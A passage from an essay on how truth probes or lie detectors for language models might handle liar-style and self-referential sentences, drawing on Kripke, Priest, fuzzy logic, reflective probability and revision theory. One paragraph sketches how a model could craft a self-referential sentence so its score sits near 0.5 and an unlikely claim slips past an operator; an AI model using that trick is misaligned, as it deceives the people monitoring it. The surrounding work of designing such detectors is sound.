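|---|---|---|---|
| Riga is in Latvia (the actual case) | true | false | paradoxical |
| Riga is in Estonia instead | false | true | paradoxical |
| Riga is in Lithuania | false | false | true |
| Latvia, with Riga in it, is a province of Estonia | true | true | false |

The wording is identical in all four rows, so a filter based only on wording cannot separate the paradoxical cases from the others. It would also need information about where Riga is. In Kripke's example, the remarks of Smith and Jones were likewise paradoxical only because of facts about Smith.

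Kripke's procedure handles the Riga answer correctly if we add a rule for "most" that gives the third sentence a value only when the remaining dashes could not change the majority. In the actual case, one sentence is true, one is false and the third has a dash, so the third never gets a value. In the Lithuanian case, the first two sentences are false after the first round, and the third becomes true in the second.

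A detector could apply the procedure by splitting a reply into sentences, running an ordinary truth probe on those that don't mention truth, and working out the rest from the probe's verdicts. Any mistakes the probe made would carry over. If it labelled "Riga is in Estonia" TRUE, the third sentence would come out FALSE, and the operator would see no sign of a paradox. A probe that scored the third sentence alone would do even worse, because it would have no facts to count from.

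The procedure can also settle cases where two speakers call each other's statements false. In another of Kripke's examples, President Nixon's former counsel John Dean asserts that everything Nixon says about the Watergate scandal is false, and Nixon asserts the same about Dean. Suppose Dean has made one other statement about Watergate, and it was true. Nixon's accusation is then false, whether or not Dean's is true. If everything else Nixon said about Watergate was also false, Dean's accusation is true. Tarski's approach has trouble with this pair because it assigns each use of "true" or "false" to a level and lets it apply only to sentences on lower levels. Each man's accusation would have to be on a higher level than the other's. A detector that answered NEITHER whenever two statements referred to each other would also get both accusations wrong.

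### Can a computer carry it out?

The marking process always finishes for a finite list of sentences that refer only to one another and to known facts. Every round before the last adds at least one mark, and no round removes any. A list of n sentences therefore needs at most n rounds, plus one to confirm that nothing changes. The five sentences above needed three rounds, plus a fourth to confirm.

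With infinitely many sentences, even infinitely many rounds may not be enough. For example, a series could start with "Snow is white", followed by "'Snow is white' is true", then the sentence calling that one true, and so on forever. Each sentence needs one more round than the one before it. The claim "Every sentence in this series is true" can be marked true only after all of them have been, so no finite round settles it. Kripke solved this by pooling the marks from all the finite rounds and then continuing with more rounds.

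Once the language includes arithmetic, no algorithm can list all the grounded truths and nothing else. For any computer program, either "This program eventually stops" or "This program never stops" is true, and both can be written as sentences about numbers. Whichever is true is grounded, so an algorithm that listed exactly the grounded truths would eventually list it. We could then find out whether any given program stops by waiting for one of the two sentences to appear. This would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can solve.

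The problem is much worse than this argument suggests. John Burgess proved in "The truth is never simple" (1986) that the set of truths in Kripke's least fixed point is Π¹₁-complete. A set of numbers is Π¹₁ if we can define it by a condition that begins "for every set of numbers" and continues in ordinary arithmetic. The grounded truths qualify because a sentence is a grounded truth exactly when it is true in every set of marks that obeys the rules. "Complete" means that an algorithm can translate any question about whether a number is in a Π¹₁ set into a question about whether some sentence is a grounded truth. So even a machine that could look up every truth of arithmetic could not list the grounded truths. Burgess also studied other theories of truth. Kremer reports that the complexity of the resulting sets ranges from Π¹₁ or Σ¹₁ up to Π¹₂ or Σ¹₂, which puts Kripke's least fixed point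 at the easier end.

This limits theories of truth more than it limits detectors. A model's reply contains finitely many sentences, and the rounds take very little computation. Finding the facts to start from is the hard part.

### The revenge problem

If the probe answers NEITHER for the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", that answer implies that the sentence is not true. But this is exactly what the sentence states, so it is true after all. Logicians call this the revenge problem, in which the status meant to solve the paradox produces a new one. NEITHER seems to work better for "This sentence is false", so the "not true" version is the harder test.

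Kripke's procedure avoids contradiction because it never marks "The liar is not true" as true. That sentence is equivalent to the liar, so it has no mark either. We can therefore state that the liar is not true only in the language we use to describe the procedure, not in the language it applies to. Kripke accepted this, and remarked that the ghost of Tarski's hierarchy was still present.

He also described a way to "close off" the language. After reaching a fixed point, we declare that every sentence not marked "true" is not true. "The liar is not true" then holds. But that sentence is the liar, so the liar holds even though the word "true" does not apply to it. "True" now describes the language as it was before closing off, so we need another word for truth in the closed-off language.

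Hartry Field replies by adding an operator, "determinately", and saying that the liar is not determinately true. A critic can respond with "This sentence is not determinately true", and Field then calls that sentence not determinately determinately true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, his theory has infinitely many such operators, each stronger than those before. Whenever a new revenge sentence uses one of them, Field can describe it with a stronger one. Critics object that no single operator describes all the defective sentences.

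Tim Maudlin gave a different reply in *Truth and Paradox* (2004), where he separated truth from permission to assert. On his view, the liar and the sentence "The liar is not true" are both neither true nor false, but we may properly assert the second anyway. The sentence "Nobody may properly assert this sentence" raises a similar problem for permission to assert, and Maudlin conceded that no set of rules for assertion can satisfy every ideal we have for them. Others, including Vann McGee and Scott Soames, have in effect argued that a theory of truth never needed to express the liar's failure to be true, because this is a further fact that the word "true" isn't meant to express.

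None of these replies is obviously wrong, but each makes the answer "neither" harder to state, which is awkward for a detector because its purpose is to give a verdict.

### The case for BOTH

Graham Priest takes the revenge problem as evidence that the liar sentence is both true and false. "Not true" covers every status other than truth, so we can rebuild the contradiction from any new status we invent for the liar. Priest therefore accepts that the liar is both true and not true, and holds that we can say so in the same language. This answer handles "This sentence is not true" more directly than any other.

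Accepting a sentence as both true and false would make ordinary logic useless, because anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose the liar sentence L is both true and false, and let M be "The moon is made of cheese". Since L is true, "L or M" is true. Since L is also false, it seems that M must be true.

Priest's "logic of paradox" blocks the last step. It uses the same tables as strong Kleene logic but reads the dash as "both true and false", and it lets us assert any sentence that is at least true. "L or M" is at least true because L is, and "not L" is at least true because L is also false. But M is simply false, so the step is invalid because it leads from two assertible premises to a false conclusion. Priest therefore has to give up reasoning by elimination as a general rule, which is a real loss. An investigator who knows that either the backup ran or the log is wrong, and that the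 log is not wrong, can conclude that the backup ran only if the claim about the log is not both true and false.

Several logicians have also adapted Kripke's construction to gluts. One way is to mark all five sentences both true and false, then remove in each round the marks that the facts rule out. Sentence 1 becomes simply true in the first round, sentence 2 in the second and sentence 3 in the third. The liar and the truth-teller keep both marks. The result matches the earlier table, except that each gap is now a glut. BOTH seems a strange answer for the truth-teller, which we could call simply true or simply false without contradiction. Other fixed points give it just one of these values, but the choice between them is arbitrary.

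The Stanford Encyclopedia shows that if "X is true" and X are always interchangeable, then saying the liar sentence ("This sentence is not true") is neither true nor false is equivalent to saying it is both. "The liar is not true" is the liar itself, so it is equivalent to "The liar is true". Similarly, "The liar is not false" is equivalent to "The liar is false". Joining the two denials gives "neither", and joining their equivalents gives "both". A defender of gaps therefore has to reject both the "neither" claim and the "both" claim, instead of asserting "neither".

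Critics of gluts ask how Priest can say that an ordinary sentence is true and *only* true. Adding "and not false" doesn't help, because in the logic of paradox we can also assert that the liar is true and not false. This matters for a lie detector, because an operator who reads "true" on a screen wants to know that the statement is not also false. Another problem is Curry's paradox, which uses a sentence such as "If this sentence is true, then 1 = 0." If the sentence were a glut, it would be at least true, and 1 = 0 would follow, provided that "if" works in the usual way. The glut theorist therefore needs a separate answer for a sentence that closely resembles the liar.

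### Two separate yes-or-no questions

A more general design allows both gaps and gluts. The logicians Nuel Belnap and Michael Dunn developed a logic with four values. *Free Quantification in Four-Valued and Fuzzy Bilattice-Valued Logics* (Běhounek, Daňková and Dvořák, 2023) presents these values as the answers to two independent questions.

| Is it true? | Is it false? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | TRUE |
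| no | yes | FALSE |
| no | no | NEITHER |
| yes | yes | BOTH |

"A and B" is at least true if both A and B are, and at least false if either is. "A or B" is at least true if either is, and at least false if both are. Negation swaps the answers to "Is it at least true?" and "Is it at least false?" The liar sentence must have the same value as its own negation. Swapping leaves "no, no" and "yes, yes" unchanged, so either verdict fits.

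*Revisiting the Dunn-Belnap logic* (Blasio, 2022) traces the four-valued logic to the mid-1970s and a hypothetical artificial reasoner whose information might be incomplete or contradictory. The values describe what the reasoner has been told. If one log records that the backup ran and another that it failed, "the backup ran" gets the value BOTH, but nobody needs to believe that the backup both ran and failed. This reading is much easier to accept than Priest's, but it is also a weaker claim, because a value that describes the reasoner's information doesn't settle what is true.

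A designer could build such a probe by training two classifiers on the same activations, one to answer "Is it true?" and the other "Is it false?". An ordinary probe has one score and one threshold, so it always gives these questions opposite answers. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* describes a probe that goes part of the way by sorting statements into true, false and neither. The "neither" class would need careful interpretation, however. If its training examples are statements about things the model has never encountered, the probe may learn to detect missing information, which isn't the problem with the liar sentence.

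### Both designs on the six statements

The table assumes that the detector gets the ordinary facts right and uses one of Kripke's procedures for sentences about truth.

| Statement | With the verdict NEITHER | With the verdict BOTH |
|---|---|---|
| "This sentence is in English." | TRUE, correctly | TRUE, correctly |
| Liar | NEITHER, subject to revenge | BOTH, if there can be true contradictions |
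| Truth-teller | NEITHER, by the least fixed point | BOTH, by the mirror-image procedure, though nothing requires it |
| Probe-defeating | No right verdict | No right verdict |
| Probe-fulfilling | TRUE or FALSE is right, NEITHER is wrong | TRUE or FALSE is right, BOTH is wrong |
| "The city of Tarvosk is in Poland." | FALSE or NEITHER, depending on one's view of empty names | FALSE, with no reason for BOTH |

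Kripke's construction doesn't settle the Tarvosk case, because it assumes that every sentence without the word "true" already has a value. Some versions of free logic, which handles names that refer to nothing, allow a gap here. Běhounek and colleagues add gluts to such a logic because nonexistent things can have contradictory properties. A square circle, for example, is round because it is a circle and not round because it is square. Tarvosk is an invented city without contradictory properties, so this reasoning doesn't support answering BOTH.

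NEITHER is clearly a better verdict than TRUE or FALSE for the liar and the truth-teller. It would be natural to use it also for the probe-defeating statement D, "The probe does not output TRUE for this sentence," because, as with the liar, neither TRUE nor FALSE can be a correct output.

But NEITHER is the wrong verdict for D. D is true whenever the probe outputs anything other than TRUE, so an output of NEITHER makes D true while classifying it as not true. Anyone who reads the log can see the mistake.

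Kripke's own construction gives the same result, because D is about a printed label and doesn't use the word "true" in the sense his theory is about. If a colleague runs the procedure after the probe has printed NEITHER, it marks D true in the first round. The procedure would leave D unmarked only if the designer treated "The probe outputs TRUE for X" as another way of writing "X is true". The probe would then print NEITHER, and D would be true.

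BOTH fails too, for a reason that depends on the detector's design. If BOTH is a separate label, a detector that prints it does not print TRUE. D is then true and not false, so the "false" half of the verdict is wrong. Alternatively, the detector could have two lights, one for each of Belnap and Dunn's questions, and D could be about the TRUE light.

| TRUE light | FALSE light | D is | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
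| on | off | false | The probe wrongly calls D true |
| off | on | true | The probe wrongly calls D false |
| on | on | false | The probe is right that D is false but also calls it true |
| off | off | true | Wrong if two dark lights mean NEITHER |

The probe-fulfilling statement, "The probe outputs TRUE for this sentence", is an even bigger problem for these designs. A probe with only two verdicts cannot get it wrong. But if a probe with a third verdict outputs NEITHER, the statement is false, so the probe is wrong. NEITHER is wrong for every statement that is only about what the probe outputs for it, because each of these statements is either true or false once there is an output. A designer might easily miss this, since the probe-fulfilling statement looks very much like the truth-teller, for which NEITHER is a reasonable answer.

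The replies to the revenge problem don't help with D. Field avoids contradiction by refusing to accept that the liar is either true or not true. To treat D the same way, he would have to refuse to accept that the log either shows TRUE or doesn't. Maudlin's distinction is for sentences that are proper to assert although they are not true, but D is true when the log shows NEITHER. Priest would need D to be both true and false, which would require a log that both shows TRUE and doesn't. Kripke could say the liar is not true by moving to a different language with a different word for truth, but D is about the same printed label whichever language we use.

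The detector can avoid a mistake about D only in the last row of the table, and only if two dark lights mean that it has given no verdict. Two dark lights would then be closer to Kripke's dash than the word NEITHER is, because the dash recorded only that the procedure had assigned no value.

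## The case for a score of one half

A designer who wants something between TRUE and FALSE may be able to use the score between 0 and 1 that a truth probe already computes. The liar sentence seems to belong at exactly one half. *The Liar and Related Paradoxes* (Vezerides and Kehagias, 2018) reports that Lotfi Zadeh, who founded fuzzy logic, in which truth comes in degrees, gave it that value. One half is reasonable for the liar sentence, but it works less well for sentences about the score itself. A trained probe can also return 0.5 for reasons unrelated to paradox.

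### Truth in degrees

Let 1 stand for fully true and 0 for fully false. If a sentence has the value x, its negation has the value 1 − x. The liar, "This sentence is not true", amounts to its own negation, so its value must satisfy

x = 1 − x

The only solution is x = 1/2.

Vezerides and Kehagias turn any finite collection of sentences about one another's truth values into a set of such equations. In one version of their rules, "A and B" gets the smaller of A's and B's values, "A or B" gets the larger, and "The value of A is b" gets 1 minus the distance between A's value and b. If "The next sentence is true" has value x and the sentence after it, "The previous sentence is false", has value y, then x = y and y = 1 − x, so both values are one half. The truth-teller gives x = x, which holds for every number from 0 to 1.

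Under these rules, one half behaves exactly like the dash in Kleene's tables, so giving the liar sentence a score of one half is close to writing Kripke's gap as a number. The main advantage of this score is that a probe can already output it.

### Scores that jump over the answer

For a sentence about its own value, let f(x) be the value it ought to have if its value is x. A consistent value is a fixed point, where f(x) = x. The graph of f lies in a square whose sides run from 0 to 1. It starts on or above the diagonal from bottom left to top right and ends on or below it. If f is continuous, the graph has no jumps, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to any finite number of sentences. Since all the rules above are continuous, Vezerides and Kehagias could prove that a consistent set of values always exists.

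Jansma points out that some simple sentences break the continuity condition. Let H be the sentence "The score of this sentence is below 0.5." Then

f(x) = 1 if x < 0.5, and f(x) = 0 if x ≥ 0.5

f takes only the values 0 and 1, so any fixed point must be one of them. But f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0, so f has no fixed point and H has no consistent score. The graph of f jumps over the diagonal at 0.5 without meeting it. Jansma concludes that graded truth avoids paradox only if we forbid exact claims about scores.

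Vezerides and Kehagias avoid this by treating exact claims as true to a degree. "The value of this sentence is 0.3" gives the equation x = 1 − |x − 0.3|, whose solution is 0.65. This is consistent, but it makes little sense for a probe. If the logged score is 0.65, the claim that the score is 0.3 is false rather than 65% true.

The liar also has a stronger version, "This sentence is not fully true." If we score it one half, it is not fully true. Since that is what the sentence states, it seems we should score it 1. A score of one half therefore has the same revenge problem as NEITHER.

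### Giving up exact self-knowledge

We can keep H's exact meaning by reading the score as a probability. H is then either true or false, and the score expresses how likely H is to be true. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and their collaborators found three ways to make such probabilities consistent.

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász studied a function P that gives probabilities to sentences, including sentences about P. MIRI, in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), called their result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Ideally, P would give correct and exact information about itself. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b, we would have

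a < P(φ) < b if and only if P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains why no such P exists. Consider the sentence "The probability of this sentence is below 1." If its probability is below 1, P must give probability 1 to that fact. But the sentence states that same fact, so its probability must also be 1, which is a contradiction. If its probability is 1, P gives probability 1 to the claim that the sentence's probability is below 1, so that probability must be below 1, which is also a contradiction.

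Christiano and colleagues kept only one direction, now known as the reflection principle:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

Applied to H, with "score" meaning the value of P, this leaves one possibility:

- If P(H) is above 0.5, P gives probability 1 to its being above 0.5. H is then certainly false, so P(H) = 0, a contradiction.
- If P(H) is below 0.5, P gives probability 1 to its being below 0.5. H is then certainly true, so P(H) = 1, a contradiction.
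- If P(H) is exactly 0.5, P gives probability 1 to its being between 0.499 and 0.501, and likewise for every narrower interval around 0.5. But the principle doesn't settle on which side of 0.5 it lies, so P can give probability 0.5 to its being below.

Yudkowsky's example in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* uses a threshold of 30%. The reasoner thinks there is about a 30% chance that its probability for the sentence is slightly under 0.3, and about a 70% chance that it is slightly over. A coauthor of the paper commented under the post that he thought this was a modest limitation, because programmers don't rely on exact comparisons between decimal numbers either.

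To prove that a suitable P exists, Christiano and colleagues matched each candidate function with the set of functions that describe its values correctly, as the principle requires. A suitable P is one that belongs to its own set. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, an extension of Brouwer's, guarantees that such a function exists but provides no method for computing it.

The tiny uncertainty has strange consequences. P gives probability one half to the claim that its score for H is at least 1/n below 0.5 for some whole number n, but it gives probability 0 to that claim for each particular n. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) reports a more extreme failure, in which P is certain that some number has a property but gives probability 0 to the claim that any of the numbers from 0 to n has it, however large n is. Demanding better behaviour runs into Tarski's theorem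 again, which *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) uses to prove that no probability function definable in arithmetic can respect all arithmetical truths. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that P must also give probability 0 to the claim that it obeys both the laws of probability and a version of the reflection principle.

A more basic problem for a lie detector is that P(H) is exactly 0.5, which makes H false, and anyone who can read that value can tell. The construction stays consistent because P lacks the exact value of P(H), but a probe's operator has it in the log.

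### Randomising at the threshold

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) starts from a problem in game theory. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If both players could predict each other perfectly, no pair of choices would be stable, because the loser would always do better by switching. The standard solution is for each player to choose at random.

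Fallenstein and colleagues applied the same idea to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about computer programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Each question has the form "Does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?" The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

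We can write a liar program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 0.5, then outputs 1 if the answer is no and 0 if it is yes. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above 0.5, the oracle would always answer yes, making 1 − q equal to 0. If 1 − q were below 0.5, the oracle would always answer no, making 1 − q equal to 1. Both cases are contradictory, so q must be 0.5, which puts the program's probability of outputting 1 exactly at the threshold, where the oracle may randomise. With a threshold of 0.8, the oracle would answer yes 20% of the time.

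Such an oracle exists, again by a fixed-point theorem. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) notes that it can even be limit computable, which means a program can produce better and better approximations to the oracle's behaviour without ever indicating how close they are.

A detector could imitate the oracle by tossing a fair coin to choose between TRUE and FALSE for the probe-defeating statement D, "The probe does not output TRUE for this sentence." D would then be true half the time, and a score of 0.5, published before the toss, would be exactly right, but the verdict would still be wrong every time. The oracle avoids this problem because questions to it are about a program's probabilities and it makes a fresh random choice each time, whereas D is about the output that the operator reads.

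### A market that settles near the threshold

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical sentences and revises them daily as results arrive from a slow theorem prover. Each probability is treated as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 0.5. The system is called a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount.

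Suppose the nth sentence in a series is "The price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents." Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows. If the sentences use a different threshold strictly between $0 and $1, the price approaches that threshold instead.

If the price were clearly below 50 cents on infinitely many of these days, the sentences for those days would all be true, and a trader who bought on those days would make unlimited profits. If the price were clearly above 50 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could profit by selling. Neither strategy works if the price approaches 50 cents.

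If a trader could buy heavily at 49.999 cents and sell heavily at 50, there might be no safe price, because trading could switch from buying to selling without balancing in between, just as f jumped over the diagonal. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require the amount each trader buys or sells to change continuously with the price. Brouwer's theorem then guarantees that safe prices exist.

With a threshold of 80 cents, the sentence's price ends up too close to 80 for efficient traders to predict which side it will fall on. To them, it has an 80% chance of being below. After day n, anyone with enough computing power can work out the price and see whether that day's sentence is true. The logical inductor accounts for this. For such a sentence with a threshold of 50 cents, it gives a probability near 0 assuming the future price will be exactly 50 cents, but roughly 0.5 assuming the price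 will be extremely close to 50 cents.

The theorem is about long series of sentences and guarantees nothing about any single one. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves call the algorithm "ultimately impractical".

Training could nevertheless push a probe towards 0.5 in much the same way. Suppose we include H in the training data and update its label after every step. While the score is below 0.5, H is true, so training raises the score. Once the score reaches 0.5, H is false, so training lowers it. With small steps, the score ends up hovering around 0.5. But when training stops, the score is fixed, and the verdict on H is wrong unless the score is exactly 0.5.

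A model could also use the pull towards 0.5 to hide an unlikely claim:

"Either the backup ran last night, or the score of this sentence is below 0.5."

Suppose the evidence suggests only a 10% chance that the backup ran. A score of 0.1 cannot be right for the whole sentence, because any score below 0.5 makes the sentence true. The kind of reasoner Christiano and colleagues describe would give it exactly 0.5, so an operator who flags only scores below 0.5 would miss the claim that the backup ran, however unlikely it was.

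### Accuracy against the laws of probability

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a sentence, from 0 to 1. Many philosophers hold that credences should obey the laws of probability, so that the credences in a sentence and its negation add up to 1. One argument for this is that for any credences that break these laws, there are others that obey them and are closer to the truth, whatever the facts are.

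Michael Caie argued in "Rational Probabilistic Incoherence" (2013) that this argument fails for sentences about one's own credences. Take H again, with "score" read as "your credence". Suppose we measure inaccuracy as the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the sentence's truth value, which is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false.

| Credence in H | Credence in not-H | H is | Inaccuracy |
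|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | true | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 0.49 | 0 | true | 0.2601 + 0 = 0.2601 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | true | 0.2601 + 0.2601 = 0.5202 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | false | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | false | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | false | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The most accurate credences are 0.5 in H and 1 in its negation, which add up to 1.5. Let x be the credence in H. If x is below 0.5, H is true and the inaccuracy of x is (1 − x)², which is always more than 0.25. If x is 0.5 or more, H is false and the inaccuracy is x², which reaches its minimum of 0.25 at x = 0.5. The negation of H is then true, so the best credence in it is 1. The most accurate credences that add up to 1 are 0.5 and 0.5, and their total inaccuracy is twice as large.

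The usual accuracy argument assumes that the facts stay the same while we compare credences, but here changing the credence in H can change whether H is true. Mahtani (2014) explains in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'* that Caie also criticised a companion argument based on calibration, the match between credences and how often claims given those credences are true.

H is the claim that a person's own credence in H is below 0.5. The most accurate credences for that person are 0.5 in H and 1 in not-H, the claim that their credence in H is at least 0.5. These add up to 1.5. The same applies to a probe that scores H and its negation separately, so an operator who checked that the two scores added up to 1 would flag the most accurate pair as faulty.

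Caie also argued from introspection, the principle that a rational person is certain of their own credences. If your credence in H is below 0.5 and you are certain of that, you should be certain of H. If it is 0.5 or more and you are certain of that, you should be certain that H is false. Each conclusion contradicts the credence you started with, so a person who obeys the laws of probability cannot also have perfect introspection.

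Campbell-Moore replies that the principle needs more careful wording. Her version begins "If it is *true* that the probability of φ is at least α", where "true" works as in Kripke's theory. She extends his marking procedure to a collection of weighted possible worlds. In outline, "The probability of φ is at least 0.7" is marked true once the worlds in which φ is already marked true have a total weight of at least 0.7. Neither H nor any claim about which side of 0.5 its probability is on is ever marked. The reworded principle therefore requires nothing in this case, and the contradiction disappears.

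On this view, H has a range of probabilities from 0 to 1 rather than a single probability. Hannes Leitgeb has proposed another approach, which derives probabilities from repeated evaluations of a sentence.

Campbell-Moore rejects the simpler solution of banning such sentences, because they can arise by accident. In her example, a candidate named Smith announces that he doesn't have high credence in anything the future Prime Minister says today. If Smith unexpectedly becomes Prime Minister, his remark was about itself. You can't tell this from the wording alone, just as you couldn't in the Riga example.

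Her reply answers the argument from introspection but is weaker against the accuracy example, which doesn't rely on that principle. If a detector must return one number for H, 0.5 is still the least inaccurate choice. A range from 0 to 1 avoids the problem by giving almost no information.

### What a trained probe's 0.5 means

None of these constructions describes an ordinary truth probe. Its score is σ(θ · (x − μ)), which equals 0.5 exactly when θ · (x − μ) = 0, meaning only that the activation vector lies on the boundary between the two verdicts. In the earlier example with θ = (3, −1) and μ = (2.5, 2.5), the vectors (2, 1) and (3, 4) both score 0.5, although they are far apart.

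A statement can score near one half for many reasons. The model may have no information about the subject, the probe may use a layer that doesn't separate true from false statements of that kind, or features that push the score in opposite directions may cancel out. There is also no reason to expect the liar sentence to score near one half. As Jansma notes, a logistic probe's scores don't follow the rules of graded truth just because they lie between 0 and 1. Some training methods even penalise a score of one half.

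The other scores are no more reliable as degrees of truth. Doubling θ would raise a score of 0.88 to 0.98 without changing any verdict.

A designer could label liar sentences 0.5 in the training data. The probe might then learn to recognise phrases such as "this sentence is not true", but it would miss paradoxes that depend on the facts, like the one about Riga. Alternatively, a separate program could solve the equations, using the probe only for the values of ordinary statements, as in the detector based on Kripke's procedure.

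### One half on the six statements

The table assumes that the detector has such a program, gets the ordinary facts right, and outputs TRUE only for scores above 0.5.

| Statement | Score | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| "This sentence is in English." | 1 | Right |
| Liar | 0.5 | The only consistent value, subject to revenge |
| Truth-teller | Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.5 is consistent, but so is every other score |
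| Probe-defeating | 0.5 | The least inaccurate score, but the statement is then true |
| Probe-fulfilling | 0 or 1 | Both are exactly right, and 0.5 is wrong |
| "The city of Tarvosk is in Poland." | 0, or 0.5 to express ignorance | Depends on what the score means |

The probe-defeating statement is true if its score is 0.5 or less and false if its score is higher. The squared error is smallest at exactly 0.5, where it is still 0.25, as in Caie's example. A wrong verdict given with full confidence would have an error of 1.

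The probe-fulfilling statement shows why one half is a poor general rule for self-reference, since a score of 0.5 there is needlessly inaccurate.

When the liar sentence and the statement about Tarvosk both score 0.5, an operator can't tell from the score alone whether more information would help. The operator could settle the statement about Tarvosk by looking at a map, but no further information would settle the liar sentence.

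## The case for reporting an oscillating verdict

An operator can't tell from a score of 0.5 why a detector failed to choose between TRUE and FALSE. For the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", a detector could be more specific by reporting that the verdict oscillates because each answer leads to the other, instead of giving a third verdict or a number.

The revision theory of truth gives exact rules for doing so. Hans Herzberger and Anil Gupta conceived it independently and published it in 1982, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth*. The standard account is a 1993 book by Gupta and Nuel Belnap.

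### Truth as a circular concept

Gupta and Belnap treat "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white" as part of the definition of "true", along with the matching line for every other sentence. The line for the liar sentence has "true" on both sides, so the definition is circular.

A circular definition can still be useful. Suppose a magazine defines a good critic as anyone whom most good critics recommend. We can't identify the good critics from this definition alone, but we can use it to revise a provisional list. We ask the people on the list whom they recommend, make a new list of everyone most of them named, and repeat. After a few rounds, some names may always be on the list, whichever list we started with, while others keep appearing and disappearing.

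The definition of "true" works the same way. Let h be a guess that labels every sentence true or false. The revised guess r(h) is:

r(h) labels A true if A holds when "true" means "labelled true by h", and labels A false otherwise.

Applying r repeatedly produces a revision sequence. The table shows what happens to the liar, the truth-teller ("This sentence is true") and a pair of sentences that refer to each other.

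| Sentence | First guess | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar | true | false | true | false | true |
| Truth-teller | true | true | true | true | true |
| Truth-teller | false | false | false | false | false |
| "The next sentence is true." | true | true | false | false | true |
| "The previous sentence is false." | true | false | false | true | true |

The liar's label flips in every round, the truth-teller keeps whatever label we gave it, and the pair returns to its first labels after four rounds. Revision can reverse a label, which Kripke's procedure never does.

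A sentence is stably true in a sequence if every guess from some round onwards labels it true. It is categorically true if this happens whatever the first guess was. Neither the liar nor the truth-teller is categorically true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that this is quite different from being neither true nor false. The theory does not imply that the liar is not true, so it avoids the simplest revenge problem.

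Revision also settles some cases that Kripke's least fixed point leaves open:

1. Sentence 2 is true or sentence 3 is true.
2. Sentence 1 is true.
3. Sentence 1 is not true.

Sentence 1 either is or isn't true, so one of sentences 2 and 3 is true, which makes sentence 1 true. Revision labels the three sentences true, true and false by round 3, whichever of the eight possible first guesses it starts from. Kripke's procedure never marks any of them, because each depends on another that is also unmarked. A defender of truth-value gaps would question the step "either is or isn't true", so the example won't change anyone's mind, but it does match how most people would reason.

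Gupta and Belnap also object that Kripke's construction fails in a language with a stronger "not", which yields a true sentence when applied to one that is neither true nor false. Revision theory uses only two truth values, so it doesn't have to exclude this "not".

As in Kripke's construction, a set of infinitely many sentences may need more than a finite number of rounds. The sequence then continues to a "limit stage" that comes after all the finite rounds. Settled sentences keep their labels there, but logicians disagree about the rest. Herzberger labelled them false, Gupta at first restored their original labels, and Gupta and Belnap later allowed either label. Under Herzberger's rule, two unrelated liar sentences both become false at the first limit stage and flip in step from then on, so "The first liar is true if and only if the second is" becomes stably true. Aladdin Yaqūb called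 this kind of agreement an artifact. A detector that handles only finite lists of sentences can ignore this dispute.

### Repeated evaluation in a detector

A detector could use revision as follows:

1. Split the reply into sentences and run an ordinary truth probe on those that aren't about truth or the detector. Their labels stay fixed.
2. Give each remaining sentence a first label.
3. Evaluate the remaining sentences again, treating the latest labels as facts.
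4. Repeat step 3 until a complete set of labels recurs.
5. Start again from other first labels and compare the results.

For each sentence, the detector then reports "settles on TRUE", "settles on FALSE", "cycles with period 2" (or another period), or "depends on the starting guess".

If n sentences remain after step 1, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of labels, so some set must recur within 2ⁿ rounds. Each set determines the next, so the sequence repeats from then on. For two sentences the limit is four rounds, which the pair in the table reaches.

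The evaluation in step 3 is a job for a separate program. One could instead add "The sentence below is false" to the prompt, run the model and the probe again, and keep updating the note. But a model can use such a note in two ways, as Schouten and colleagues point out. It can take the note as true because someone asserted it, or it can ignore the assertion and rely on its own belief about the matter. Only the first would carry out the revision rule. The score might also move for unrelated reasons. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that information a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end. An operator who saw the score flip between passes could not tell whether the logic or the longer prompt had caused it. (Scores that go up and down across a model's layers in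 a single pass are a different phenomenon.)

### Patterns that NEITHER hides

Kripke's least fixed point gives no value to any sentence in this table, so a detector based on it would answer NEITHER every time.

| Sentences | Result of repeated evaluation |
|---|---|
| Liar | Cycles with period 2 |
| Truth-teller | Settles on its first label |
| "The next sentence is true." "The previous sentence is false." | Both cycle with period 4 |
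| "The next sentence is false." "The previous sentence is false." | Settle on opposite labels if they start with opposite labels, otherwise cycle with period 2 |
| "The liar is true, or the liar is not true." | Settles on TRUE |

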